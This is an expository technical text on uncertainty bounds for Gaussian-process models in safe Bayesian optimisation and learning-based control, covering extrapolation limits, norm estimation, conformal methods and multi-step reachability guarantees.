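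The bound accounts for the error from dropping frequencies, but it doesn't make the function space more realistic, because the functions in it are still analytic and the frequency grid also makes them periodic. In the pendulum test, the angular velocity ranged from −3 to 3 and the period was 1.2 times that range, or 7.2. The two extremes are 6 apart, but only 1.2 apart around the cycle. With a lengthscale of 1, the kernel would give the function's values at the two extremes a correlation of about 0.49, so readings at one end would narrow the uncertainty band at the other. Jagdt and colleagues show that this effect fades exponentially as the period grows beyond the domain. A longer period needs more frequencies for the same accuracy, which increases computing time.

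## Can data show that the assumptions hold beyond the data?

Every band so far depends on a kernel, a norm limit, a slope limit or a prior that the engineer supplies. She can check these against her measurements inside the data region, but no amount of data from that region is enough to check them outside it.

### A bump that leaves no trace

Let $f$ be the true function, and let $g$ be a function that is zero throughout the data region and non-zero somewhere outside it. Within the data region, a machine governed by $f+g$ produces the same readings as one governed by $f$, however many readings are taken. Any test on those readings therefore rejects $f$ and $f+g$ with the same probability. If $g$ is negative enough to make $f+g$ unsafe at a remote input where $f$ is safe, only an assumption can rule out $f+g$.

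A Matérn kernel does not exclude such bumps. Wenzel and colleagues use the fact that its RKHS contains the same functions as a Sobolev space, which only requires derivatives up to some order to have finite mean square. Every smooth bump of finite width meets that condition. The bump does have a price, however. Among all functions that are zero on the data region $S$ and equal $-c$ at $x$, the smallest norm is

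$$\frac{c}{\eta_S(x)},$$

where $\eta_S(x)$ is the irreducible uncertainty that Hübotter and colleagues defined. For a dip of depth 1 beyond the end of an interval, with prior variance 1, the prices are as follows.

| Distance beyond the data, in lengthscales | Smallest norm, Matérn 1/2 | Smallest norm, Matérn 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

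Let $s$ be the function of smallest norm that matches $f$ on the data region. Adding a bump $g$ that is zero on that region gives $\|s+g\|_k^2=\|s\|_k^2+\|g\|_k^2$. If $s$ has norm 2, adding a dip of depth 3 one lengthscale away from the region raises the norm to at least 4.2 under the Matérn 3/2 kernel. A norm limit of $B=5$ allows such a dip and $B=4$ rules it out, but the data fit both limits equally well.

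Data do narrow the band for a given $B$. For exact readings, Wenzel and colleagues give the sharper inequality

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\sigma(x)\sqrt{\|f\|_k^2-\|\mu\|_k^2}\,.$$

In the running example, the posterior mean has norm 1, so a limit of 2 on the true norm gives a band of 1.73 standard deviations instead of 2. The readings show how much of the limit the known part of the function uses up, but not that the true norm is within the limit.

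The squared exponential kernel excludes every bump only by assumption, and the engineer's readings would be the same if that assumption were false.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, state the general result that the distribution of the data determines the average response at an input only if that input lies in the distribution's support. Elsewhere, identifying the average requires an additional assumption, such as a parametric formula, a constraint like periodicity, or a known physical mechanism. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar limit in control, where nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

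Pfister and Bühlmann propose an assumption that takes its numbers from the data. They suppose that the function's $q$-th derivative, in every direction, stays within the range it has inside the data region $D$. Taylor's theorem then limits the function everywhere. With one input, for $x$ to the right of the data, the lower limit is

$$\sup_{x_0\in D}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{q-1}f^{(j)}(x_0)\frac{(x-x_0)^j}{j!}+\inf_{z\in D}f^{(q)}(z)\,\frac{(x-x_0)^q}{q!}\right],$$

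and the upper limit swaps the supremum and infimum. Both limits equal $f$ inside the data region. They are also as tight as the assumption permits, since on a bounded, closed domain functions that satisfy it come arbitrarily close to each of them.

The engineer no longer has to supply a Lipschitz constant, but she must choose $q$. Suppose she knows the earlier function, $1+x^2/4-0.1(x^3-x)$, perfectly between −1 and 1. Its value at $x=4$ is −1, which is unsafe. With $q=1$ the limits at $x=4$ are about −0.9 and 2.2, so she would not certify the input, although the interval narrowly misses the true value. With $q=2$ the limits are 1.7 and 7.1, so she would certify it, and nothing in the function's behaviour between −1 and 1 favours one choice of $q$ over the other.

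### Learning the kernel settings

Researchers have nevertheless tried to learn parts of the assumptions from data. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, start with the lengthscales. Fitting gives a single value for each lengthscale, even when much shorter values are also compatible with the data. If a lengthscale is too long, the band is too narrow away from the data.

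Their method begins with a prior distribution over the lengthscales, called a hyperprior, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then picks a lower limit $\ell'_i$ and an upper limit $\ell''_i$ for each lengthscale, so that the resulting box holds at least $1-\delta$ of the updated probability. The band is centred on the posterior mean for any lengthscales in the box, usually the best-fitting ones, but takes its standard deviation from the shortest. The scaling factor is

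$$\bar\beta=\gamma\left(\max_{\ell'\le\ell\le\ell''}\beta(\ell)+\frac{2\|\mathbf y\|}{\tau}\right),\qquad \gamma=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\ell''_i/\ell'_i}\,,$$

where $\beta(\ell)$ is a factor that would be valid, except with probability $\rho$, if the lengthscales were known to be $\ell$. The second term covers the difference between posterior means for different lengthscales. It is the same large term that appears in the bound of Lübsen and colleagues.

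By the theorem, this band contains the function at every input with probability at least $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$. But $\gamma$ grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. If the engineer knows each lengthscale only to within a factor of four, $\gamma$ is 2 for one dimension and 64 for six.

Beyond the data, the result relies on two assumptions: the function is a draw from a GP with the chosen type of kernel and lengthscales that come from the hyperprior, and the same lengthscales apply across the whole domain. The second assumption is the weak point for extrapolation. For example, readings from a robot arm in free motion favour long lengthscales, and the method would also use them where the arm touches the table. With very little data, the inferred lengthscales depend almost entirely on the hyperprior.

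In their experiments, Capone and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\bar\beta$ to 2, because the theoretical values were too conservative to use. They compared their band with the bands from an ordinary fitted GP and a fully Bayesian GP, which averages over the possible settings. The table gives the share of test readings that fell outside each band.

| Data set, training readings | Widened band | Ordinary GP | Fully Bayesian GP |
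|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide, 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not run |

The widened band is clearly better, most of all on the robot arm. But the theorem does not cover these bands, and on the house prices more data made the result worse, perhaps because the box of plausible lengthscales shrank. The experimenters also chose the test points at random from the same data sets, so the table is weak evidence about extrapolation. A control test comes closer to testing extrapolation. With only 10 readings from a simulated one-link arm, a controller based on the widened band reached the required accuracy, and controllers based on the other two bands did not.

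### Estimating the norm from samples

The norm is harder to learn than a lengthscale. Any estimate computed from readings in the data region has the same distribution under $f$ and under $f+g$, even though the norm of $f+g$ can be arbitrarily large. So no estimator can give a valid upper limit on the norm for every function in the space, and each method below needs an assumption that excludes the large bumps.

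Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, replace SafeOpt's guessed norm limit with an estimate that they update after every trial. A neural network makes a first estimate from the norm of the posterior mean and the density of the sampling, having learned from artificial functions with known norms. The algorithm then checks this estimate against $q$ random functions. Each is a sum of many kernels,

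$$\rho_j(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{\hat N}\alpha_s\,k(x,x_s).$$

The first coefficients make $\rho_j$ pass through the readings, up to noise. The algorithm draws the rest at random between $-\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$, and scatters their centres over the domain. It accepts the estimate $B$ if

$$B\ \ge\ \frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q\|\rho_j\|_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)\,R^2}{2q}}\,,$$

where $R$ is here the difference between the largest and smallest norms that the random functions can have. If the estimate fails this check, the algorithm generates more random functions, up to a maximum, and then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor that the user has chosen.

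An estimate that passes the check is at least as large as the true norm with probability $1-\delta$, provided that the true norm does not exceed the average norm of the random functions. The guarantee depends almost entirely on this condition, because the theorem controls only the error from using a finite number of random functions. It does not address the engineer's worry, which is whether the machine resembles those functions. Tokmak and colleagues say that the condition can fail when the true norm is large, the readings are few and $\bar\alpha$ is too small.

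For a test function of norm 1, the check required a limit of 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Another test, on a function of norm 2, deliberately used settings that were too optimistic. PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe, while SafeOpt with a fixed limit of 0.4 tried an unsafe setting. PACSBO also tuned a real Furuta pendulum without a failure, though in only 15 trials. The paper proves a guarantee for the norm estimate but not for the safety of the whole procedure.

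The follow-up, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, supplies the missing safety proof. It generates $m$ random functions, sorts them by norm, discards the $r$ largest and takes the largest norm that remains, or the neural network's estimate if that is higher. The number $r$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{m}{i}\gamma^i(1-\gamma)^{m-i}\le\kappa .$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the permitted probability that the limit is too low, and $\kappa$ is the permitted probability that the random functions are unrepresentative. With the paper's settings of $m=1{,}000$, $\gamma=10\%$ and $\kappa=1\%$, the algorithm may discard nearly 80 functions. By the safety theorem, with $\delta=1\%$ for the noise, we can be 99% confident that all trials are safe with probability at least $0.9\times0.99$, or 89%.

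The theorem assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from one distribution. Tokmak and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, and that their method therefore imposes a prior and is essentially Bayesian.

In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for two, well within the permitted 10%. However, the test functions were also random sums of kernels, and the readings came from the whole domain, so the test could hardly have exposed a failure of the assumption outside the data.

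Another part of the paper gives a reason to expect such failures. To explore faster, the algorithm also estimates separate norms for small cubes around the readings. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the roughest behaviour probably lies in the unsafe regions. The reward can change abruptly at the border of stability, because a system that multiplies its state by 0.9999 at each step settles down, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 eventually diverges. If the unsafe side is rougher, readings from the safe side give a norm estimate that is too low for it. The small cubes help only if they don't reach across the border.

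The method stayed safe on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters and in 30 trials on a real Furuta pendulum. SafeOpt often violated the limits in the simulations when given a low guess for the norm, and with a high guess it mostly explored little or stopped early.

Wenzel and colleagues avoid extrapolating beyond the sampled region by sampling the whole domain. They evaluate the function on finer and finer grids, record the norm of the smoothest curve through each set of points, and extrapolate these norms to zero grid spacing. For $\sin 2\pi x$ under a Matérn 5/2 kernel, their upper estimate was 65.0 against a true norm of 64.7. The theory covers functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and the samples must be noise-free and safe to take everywhere in the domain. An engineer can meet these conditions when replacing a slow computer program with a fast approximation,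 but not when working with a robot that must stay out of part of its domain.

According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), it is still unclear how to set a GP's hyperparameters for a truly unknown objective.

### Why held-out errors do not help outside the data

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage even with a wrong kernel, provided the new point is exchangeable with the held-out ones. To get 95% coverage from 99 held-out readings, the engineer sets the multiplier $\hat q$ to the 95th smallest ratio of error to stated standard deviation. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the 100 points is equally likely, so the new point's ratio is equally likely to have any rank and has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

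The argument assumes nothing about the function, but it fails if the engineer picks the new input outside the data region, because the new ratio may then almost always be the largest. In the cubic example, the polynomial kernel's $\hat q$ from held-out readings between −1 and 1 is about 2, if the stated standard deviation includes the noise. The band at $x=4$ is therefore hardly wider than before and still misses the true value.

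Reweighting can correct for some differences between calibration and use. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each held-out ratio by $w(X_i)$, where $w(x)$ is the probability density of input $x$ in use divided by its density in calibration. The relation between inputs and readings has to stay the same, and the engineer has to know $w$. The new point also receives a share of the total weight,

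$$p(x)=\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+\sum_i w(X_i)} ,$$

which the method places at infinity because the new error is unknown. If $p(x)$ exceeds the permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the band is infinitely wide.

With 99 held-out readings whose weights average 1, the band is infinite wherever $w(x)$ exceeds 5.2, as it does for an input six times as common in use as in calibration. Where the calibration density is zero, $w(x)$ isn't defined, and the theorem excludes this case by requiring that inputs impossible in calibration also be impossible in use. Reweighting can make the errors measured at rare inputs count for more, but no errors have been measured outside the data region. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) bases its treatment of shifted inputs on the same density ratio.

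Safe exploration is more complicated because the procedure chooses each new input based on earlier readings. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this feedback from an ordinary shift, in which the new distribution is fixed in advance, and extends the weights to cover the feedback. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new policy may diverge from a reference policy already known to be safe, which is a sensible use of the method and amounts to staying near the data.

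### A guaranteed rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that allows some unsafe trials but keeps their share below a chosen rate $\alpha$, whatever the safety function looks like. It needs at least one setting known to be safe.

The algorithm works like SafeOpt but adjusts $\beta$ after each trial. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if trial $t$ was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps a running score of excess violations,

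$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha_{\text{algo}}),$$

with a step size $\eta$ and an internal target $\alpha_{\text{algo}}$ slightly below $\alpha$. It then chooses $\beta$ so that a normal variable lies within $\beta$ standard deviations of its mean with probability $\Delta_{t+1}$. A score of 0.95 gives $\beta=1.96$, a score of zero or less gives $\beta=0$, and a score of 1 or more gives an infinite $\beta$, which leaves only the settings known to be safe from the start.

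The proof relies on that last case. Once the score reaches 1, no further violation can occur until it has fallen below 1 again, so the score can never exceed $1+\eta(1-\alpha_{\text{algo}})$. The score is a running count of violations minus the allowance, so a limit on the score is a limit on the count. For $T$ trials with exact safety readings, the choice

$$\alpha_{\text{algo}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha-1-\frac{1-\Delta_1}{\eta}\right)$$

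gives a violation rate of at most $\alpha$. This is a certainty, not a probability. The proof does need $\alpha_{\text{algo}}$ not to be negative, so $T\alpha$ must exceed 1. The method has to be allowed at least one unsafe trial, because it learns that $\beta$ was too small only after a violation.

An example shows what the guarantee means in practice. Let $T=50$, $\alpha=10\%$, $\eta=2$ and $\Delta_1=0$, so the procedure may make five unsafe trials. It starts with $\beta=0$. In the running example the posterior mean is positive everywhere after the reading at zero, so every input on the line passes the test. If the first trial turns out to be unsafe, the score jumps to 1.86, and the next seven trials must all use a setting known to be safe. The band beyond the data was wrong, and the procedure made up for it with trials where it had nothing to learn about safety. (A starting score close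 to 1 would be more cautious.)

When readings are noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading is above zero by a margin. For 25 trials, normally distributed noise and a reliability of 90%, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The violation rate then stays below $\alpha$ with probability at least 90%, if the user knows an upper limit on how often the noise is large and positive.

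Zhang and colleagues tested SAFE-BOCP on an artificial function with a GP whose lengthscale was three times too long. With a target violation rate of 30% over 50 trials, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the target throughout, while SafeOpt exceeded it for much of the run. When the kernel and the norm bound were right, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 trials and reached 83% of the best possible value. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with a permitted violation rate of 10%. The weaker guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the assumptions are wrong.

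Whether a violation rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each violation does. In one test, which recommended films to users, a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe, so a few failures would do little harm. For a drone flying near the floor, a violation rate of 10% would mean repeated crashes.

Later work keeps this kind of guarantee. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) restates the same update rule. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies a similar idea to the choice between a task controller and a backup controller. Its method limits the long-run rate of errors while the task controller is in use, but it doesn't certify that the backup controller is safe. Unlike SAFE-BOCP, it has no setting known to be safe that it can always return to.

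### What measurements can do

Data can show that an assumption is false within the region they cover, sometimes before any harm occurs. Suppose the true function is $\cos 5x$, and the engineer has assumed a norm of at most 2 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. After the reading of 1 at zero, she measures at $x=0.2$, which is safe, and gets 0.54. Any function that passes through both points has a norm of at least 2.4 under her kernel and a slope of at least 2.3 somewhere between them. She therefore knows that both assumptions are false before she reaches 0.31, where the function turns negative. If she had gone straight to the edge of LoSBO's certified radius of 0.45, she would have learned this from an unsafe trial.

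Taking more measurements can even cast doubt on the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues note that if the function lies outside the RKHS, the norms of the interpolants grow without limit as exact measurements become denser. Tests that find no problem are weaker evidence than tests that find one, because they cover only the inputs tested.

New measurements can also extend the checked region. A bump at $x$ appears in the readings only once the engineer measures near $x$. The on-the-fly controller of Capone and colleagues works this way, but it still needs its norm limit, because without some such assumption nobody can say how new data affect the worst-case error.

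Short steps make that assumption much easier to satisfy. According to the table of minimum bump norms, a norm limit of 10 under the Matérn 3/2 kernel rules out a hidden dip of depth 1 within 0.1 lengthscales of the data. A full lengthscale away, the limit would have to be below 1.2 to rule out the same dip. An engineer who measures every 0.1 lengthscales can therefore allow for far rougher functions than one who certifies a whole lengthscale at once.

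The assumptions can fail even a short distance outside the checked region. If the robot arm's lengthscale is ten centimetres, a contact force that rises by one unit within a millimetre of that region has a norm of at least 385, far above the limit of 10. No reading would show the error until the arm hit the table.

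## Does a bound for one step survive many steps?

An engineer tuning settings can keep each trial close to earlier ones, but a controller has less choice because the machine's next state depends on the machine as well as on the action. To check an action, the controller must predict the state several steps ahead. If its GP was trained to predict one step at a time, the controller must feed each uncertain prediction back in as the next input. The set of possible states usually grows with every step, so it can extend outside the region of the training data even if the machine starts in the middle of it.

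### How one-step errors add up

Suppose that the model's prediction of one step is never wrong by more than $e$, and that the model moves two states at distance $d$ to states at most $L\,d$ apart. If $x_k$ is the real state and $\hat x_k$ the predicted one, then

$$\|x_{k+1}-\hat x_{k+1}\|\ \le\ e+L\,\|x_k-\hat x_k\| .$$

From a known starting state, the error after $T$ steps is therefore at most

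$$e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{T-1}).$$

The table gives this limit for $e=0.01$. In its last column, $e$ is 0.01 only at the data and grows with distance from them.

| Steps | $L=0.9$ | $L=1.2$ | $L=0.9$, with $e$ growing away from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 1.87 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 455 | 11.6 |

With $L=0.9$, the model brings states closer together, and the error never exceeds 0.1. With $L=1.2$, the error bound soon becomes too large to be useful. In that case, if the data extend 0.3 to either side of the predicted path, the set of possible states first extends beyond the data at the eleventh step.

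For the last column, suppose that the data lie along the predicted path and that the one-step error limit rises by 0.2 per unit of distance from it. A real state at distance $d$ from the path then has an error limit of $0.01+0.2\,d$, and the growth factor becomes $0.9+0.2=1.1$. An engineer who looked only at the model would conclude that errors die out, but the real machine may push states apart where she has no data. (The growth slows once the GP's band reaches its full width far from the data, but a band that wide certifies very little.)

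A controller can limit error growth by measuring the state after every step. Each prediction then starts from a nearly exact state, so errors build up over the length of the plan, not the whole run. Feedback within the plan also helps because it lowers $L$. The planner of Knuth and colleagues took feedback furthest by requiring that the robot be able to return to its planned path after every step.

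### Moment matching

Moment matching, the most widely used method for predicting many steps ahead, doesn't bound the error. It starts from a normal distribution over the current state and passes it through the GP. The resulting distribution is generally not normal, so the method replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, then repeats the process for the next step. PILCO, an algorithm that learns control policies from little data, plans this way.

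*Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how moment matching can fail badly. A state $x$ between −1 and 1 moves to $x^4$ with its sign kept, so it quickly approaches zero, and any other state stays where it is. If the starting state has mean 0 and variance 0.6, about 20% of the paths start outside the interval and remain there. Moment matching, applied directly to this function, nevertheless shrinks the standard deviation from 0.77 to less than 0.005 within five steps, so a controller that relied on it would treat the machine as almost certainly settled at zero.

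### A bound on the model's own trajectories

Polymenakos and colleagues replace the approximation with a guaranteed bound. They surround the predicted state at each step with a box and choose the size of the next box as follows. Let $p_t$ be a limit on the probability that the state is outside its box at step $t$. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the GP's random function sends at least one state in this box outside the next one. Then

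$$p_{t+1}\le p_t+q_t .$$

The published bound multiplies $q_t$ by the probability of being inside the box, which makes little difference when failures are rare. The method picks the smallest next box that keeps $p_{t+1}$ below the permitted failure probability. It limits $q_t$ using the largest posterior variance in the current box, so the next box grows quickly once the current one extends beyond the data. In the worst case, the time needed to find that variance grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

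One test used a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill. The GP learned from 500 random actions and then predicted the effects of five planned ones, with a permitted failure probability of 10% at each step. The bound on the velocity error grew from 0.020 to 0.595, which is more than the highest speed in the plan. The bound on the position error grew from 0.020 to 0.225.

The theorem applies to trajectories of the GP model. It assumes that the real dynamics are a draw from that GP, with the correct kernel settings, and Polymenakos and colleagues leave any mismatch between the model and the real system to future work. If a robot arm's GP has learned only free motion, the bound correctly describes where the modelled arm could go, but it doesn't account for the real arm hitting a table.

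The bounds were compared with the real systems, which were simulated. Of 1,000 runs of the car, 91.6% stayed within the bounds. In tests with feedback controllers on five simple systems, between 3% and 10% of the transitions violated the bounds. The permitted violation rate was 10% in both cases. These results suggest that the GPs were accurate in the regions tested, but the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

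### Ellipsoids that end in a safe set

A guarantee about the real machine has to account for the model's error. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) do this by enclosing the possible states in ellipsoids. The dynamics consist of a known physical model and an unknown part $g$ whose RKHS norm the engineer can bound. Given an ellipsoid that contains the current state, the method computes the ellipsoid for the next time step.

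1. It replaces the physical model with a straight-line approximation around the ellipsoid's centre, which turns the ellipsoid into another ellipsoid.
2. It takes the GP's prediction of $g$ at the centre and allows for an error in each state variable of
$$\beta\,\sigma+L_g\,r+\tfrac12 L_h\,r^2 .$$
3. It adds this error to the ellipsoid from the first step and encloses the result in a slightly larger ellipsoid.

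Here $\sigma$ is the GP's standard deviation at the centre, $r$ is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid, $L_g$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$, and $L_h$ bounds how fast the slope of the physical model changes. With one state variable and a linear physical model that multiplies the state by 0.9, each step multiplies the half-width of the set by $0.9+L_g$ and then adds $\beta\sigma$. Setting $L_g=0.2$ and $\beta\sigma=0.01$ gives the last column of the first table.

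Because the GP band holds at all inputs at once, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the ellipsoids contain the real state at every step. This guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows, but the ellipsoids may become too large to use.

The controller therefore plans only a few steps ahead and requires the last ellipsoid to lie inside a terminal safe set, where a known backup controller can keep the machine. It carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it finishes the old one and switches to the backup controller. A bound that holds for only a few steps can keep the machine safe indefinitely, as long as the engineer can supply the safe set and backup controller from the start.

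Koller and colleagues tested how far ahead the method should plan on a simulated inverted pendulum, starting with 25 readings from the safe set. With a one-step plan, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe set. Four-step plans yielded the most information. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe set, which slowed exploration at first. These runs used $\beta=2$, so the theorem does not cover them. With a $\beta$ large enough for the theorem to hold, the best plan would probably have been shorter than four steps.

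A longer version of the work, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, compares the method with a controller that relies on a normal approximation alone. A simulated cart had to travel along a rail without dropping the pole it was balancing or overshooting the end. Both controllers used a normal approximation to plan for performance, but the paper's method also had to have a two-step return plan made of ellipsoids. Each setting had 48 runs.

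| Steps in the performance plan | Failed runs without return plan | Failed runs with return plan | Final cost without | Final cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs count only successful runs, and lower is better. The return plan clearly prevented failures, and with 15 steps it barely reduced performance. But the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the ellipsoids. Koller and colleagues suggest that the other controller failed with five steps because it ignored the long-term effect of its actions on safety, and with 15 steps because it often found no acceptable plan and had no fallback. This experiment also used $\beta=2$. At 95% confidence, 48 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

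### Barrier functions

Barrier functions avoid propagating sets of states altogether. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, apply them to a machine that follows $x_{k+1}=f(x_k)+v_k$, with an unknown function $f$ and random noise $v_k$ of limited size. The engineer looks for a function $W$ of the state that is never negative, is at most $\eta$ at every starting state and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. From any safe state $x$, its average value may rise by at most a small amount $b$ in one step:

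$$\mathbb E\big[W(f(x)+v)\big]\le W(x)+b .$$

The machine then stays safe for $N$ steps with probability at least

$$1-(\eta+b\,N).$$

$W$ starts at $\eta$ or less and gains at most $b$ per step on average, while a failure requires it to reach 1. A non-negative quantity with such a low average can rarely reach 1. The bound on the failure probability grows linearly with the number of steps, not exponentially.

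Because $f$ is unknown, Reed and colleagues divide the safe set into small regions and require the inequality to hold for every value of $f$ that the GP's error band allows. They therefore need a valid band throughout the safe set, including parts the machine may never visit. A wide band in one unexplored region can raise $b$ and weaken the guarantee for every starting state.

The paper derives two bands under a limit on the RKHS norm of $f$. The deterministic band allows for the worst possible noise in the readings, while the probabilistic band relies on independent, zero-mean noise partly cancelling. The table compares certificates based on these bands with one based on an earlier deterministic band. The ten-step figures follow from the formula if the engineer keeps the same barrier.

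| Simulated system | Error band | $b$ | Safe for one step | Safe for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | earlier deterministic | 0.499 | 50% | no guarantee |
| Pendulum | new deterministic | 0.077 | 92% | 23% |
| Pendulum | new probabilistic | 0.000001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Linear, four variables | earlier deterministic | 0.249 | 75% | no guarantee |
| Linear, four variables | new deterministic | 0.172 | 83% | no guarantee |
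| Linear, four variables | new probabilistic | 0.000001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

All of these certificates concern the real system, and the figures in the probabilistic rows have a stated confidence of 95%. The paper doesn't fully justify that confidence. The theorem, as written, shows that the probabilistic band holds with 95% probability at each input separately, but the barrier requires it to hold at all inputs at once. The deterministic bands don't have this problem, but they certify little beyond a few steps.

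The experiments also used deep kernels. Reed and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that the norm limit for an ordinary kernel carries over to the learned one, but they do not prove it. If the limit is wrong, even the deterministic certificates are no longer justified.

### Keeping one function for the whole trajectory

Ellipsoids are wider than necessary because they allow the model's error to change arbitrarily from one step to the next. The unknown function is fixed, so the model makes the same error whenever the machine repeats an action in the same state.

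An error bound over many steps can be far too large if it treats a constant unknown as though it could change at every step. Suppose a machine follows $x_{k+1}=-x_k+a$, where $a$ is an unknown constant between −0.01 and 0.01, and the model uses $a=0$. The error after two steps is $-a+a=0$, and it is also zero after 100 steps. A method that lets $a$ take its worst value separately at each step gives an error bound of 1 after 100 steps.

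Drawing a new random model error at each step can underestimate the accumulated error. Suppose a system follows $x_{k+1}=x_k+a$, where $a$ is a fixed but unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 100 steps the accumulated error is $100\,a$, which has a standard deviation of 1. If $a$ is instead redrawn independently at each step, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 0.1, ten times too small. Moment matching in its usual form has the same fault, because it treats the GP's errors at successive steps as independent.

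In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) draw many complete functions from the GP posterior and follow each one along the whole plan. A computer can't store a complete random function, so it draws the function's value at the first state, treats that value as an additional reading, and draws the next value from the updated GP. This way, the function has the same value if the path returns to an earlier state.

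The guarantee relies on having enough functions that at least one lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the true function at every input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-(C+\varphi(\epsilon))}\big)}$$

functions. The term $e^{-\varphi(\epsilon)}$ is the probability that a draw from the zero-mean prior stays within $\epsilon$ of zero everywhere. The constant $C$ limits how far the true function is from the posterior mean, measured by half the squared norm of their difference under the posterior kernel, and it depends on the norm limit $B$. The true function itself need not be a draw from the GP.

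Prajapat and colleagues then put a ball around each simulated path. Without noise, and if the error enters the state unscaled, its radius after $k$ steps is

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1}),$$

where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics. Together, the balls contain the real trajectory at all steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is the same growth formula as at the start, but it applies only to the small remainder $\epsilon$ and not to the full width of the GP's band. Limited noise adds to $\epsilon$ at every step.

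The number of functions required can be very large. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of the formula for draws from the prior, in which $C$ is $B^2/2$ for one state variable. For a failure probability of 1%, this version requires 32 functions for $B=2$, 1.2 million for $B=5$ and more than $10^{22}$ for $B=10$, even ignoring $\varphi(\epsilon)$. The paper acknowledges that the number can be large and reports that far fewer were enough in practice.

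Prajapat and colleagues compared their method with the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues on a simulated car making an emergency lane change. The plan had 51 steps of 0.06 seconds. The ellipsoids became extremely large within 14 steps, after which the computation failed. With up to 20 million sampled functions, the new method's set stayed narrow enough to show that the car would remain on the track for the whole manoeuvre. Feedback reduced the growth factor to 1.0016, so the balls at the end were only about 53 times as large as at the first step.

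In a second test, planning with 70 functions was enough to swing a simulated pendulum upright without violating a limit, with a stated safety probability of 99.9%. One planning step took about 0.1 seconds on a fast computer, roughly seven times the pendulum's time step.

Neither test provides much evidence about extrapolation, because the pendulum's training inputs formed a grid over the range in which it moved, and the car's grid probably did the same. The experimenters also estimated the probability behind $\varphi(\epsilon)$ by counting samples, so the stated guarantees depend on that estimate. Outside the region of the training data, posterior draws differ widely, so an engineer would need many more of them to get one close to the true function.

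*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the idea to a machine that learns over repeated episodes. It draws its functions once, from the prior, and after each episode clips them to the GP's error band. A new policy must keep the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit on every sampled function, with a safety margin of

$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,T^2\,c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

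where $n$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps, $c_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise in the machine's motion.

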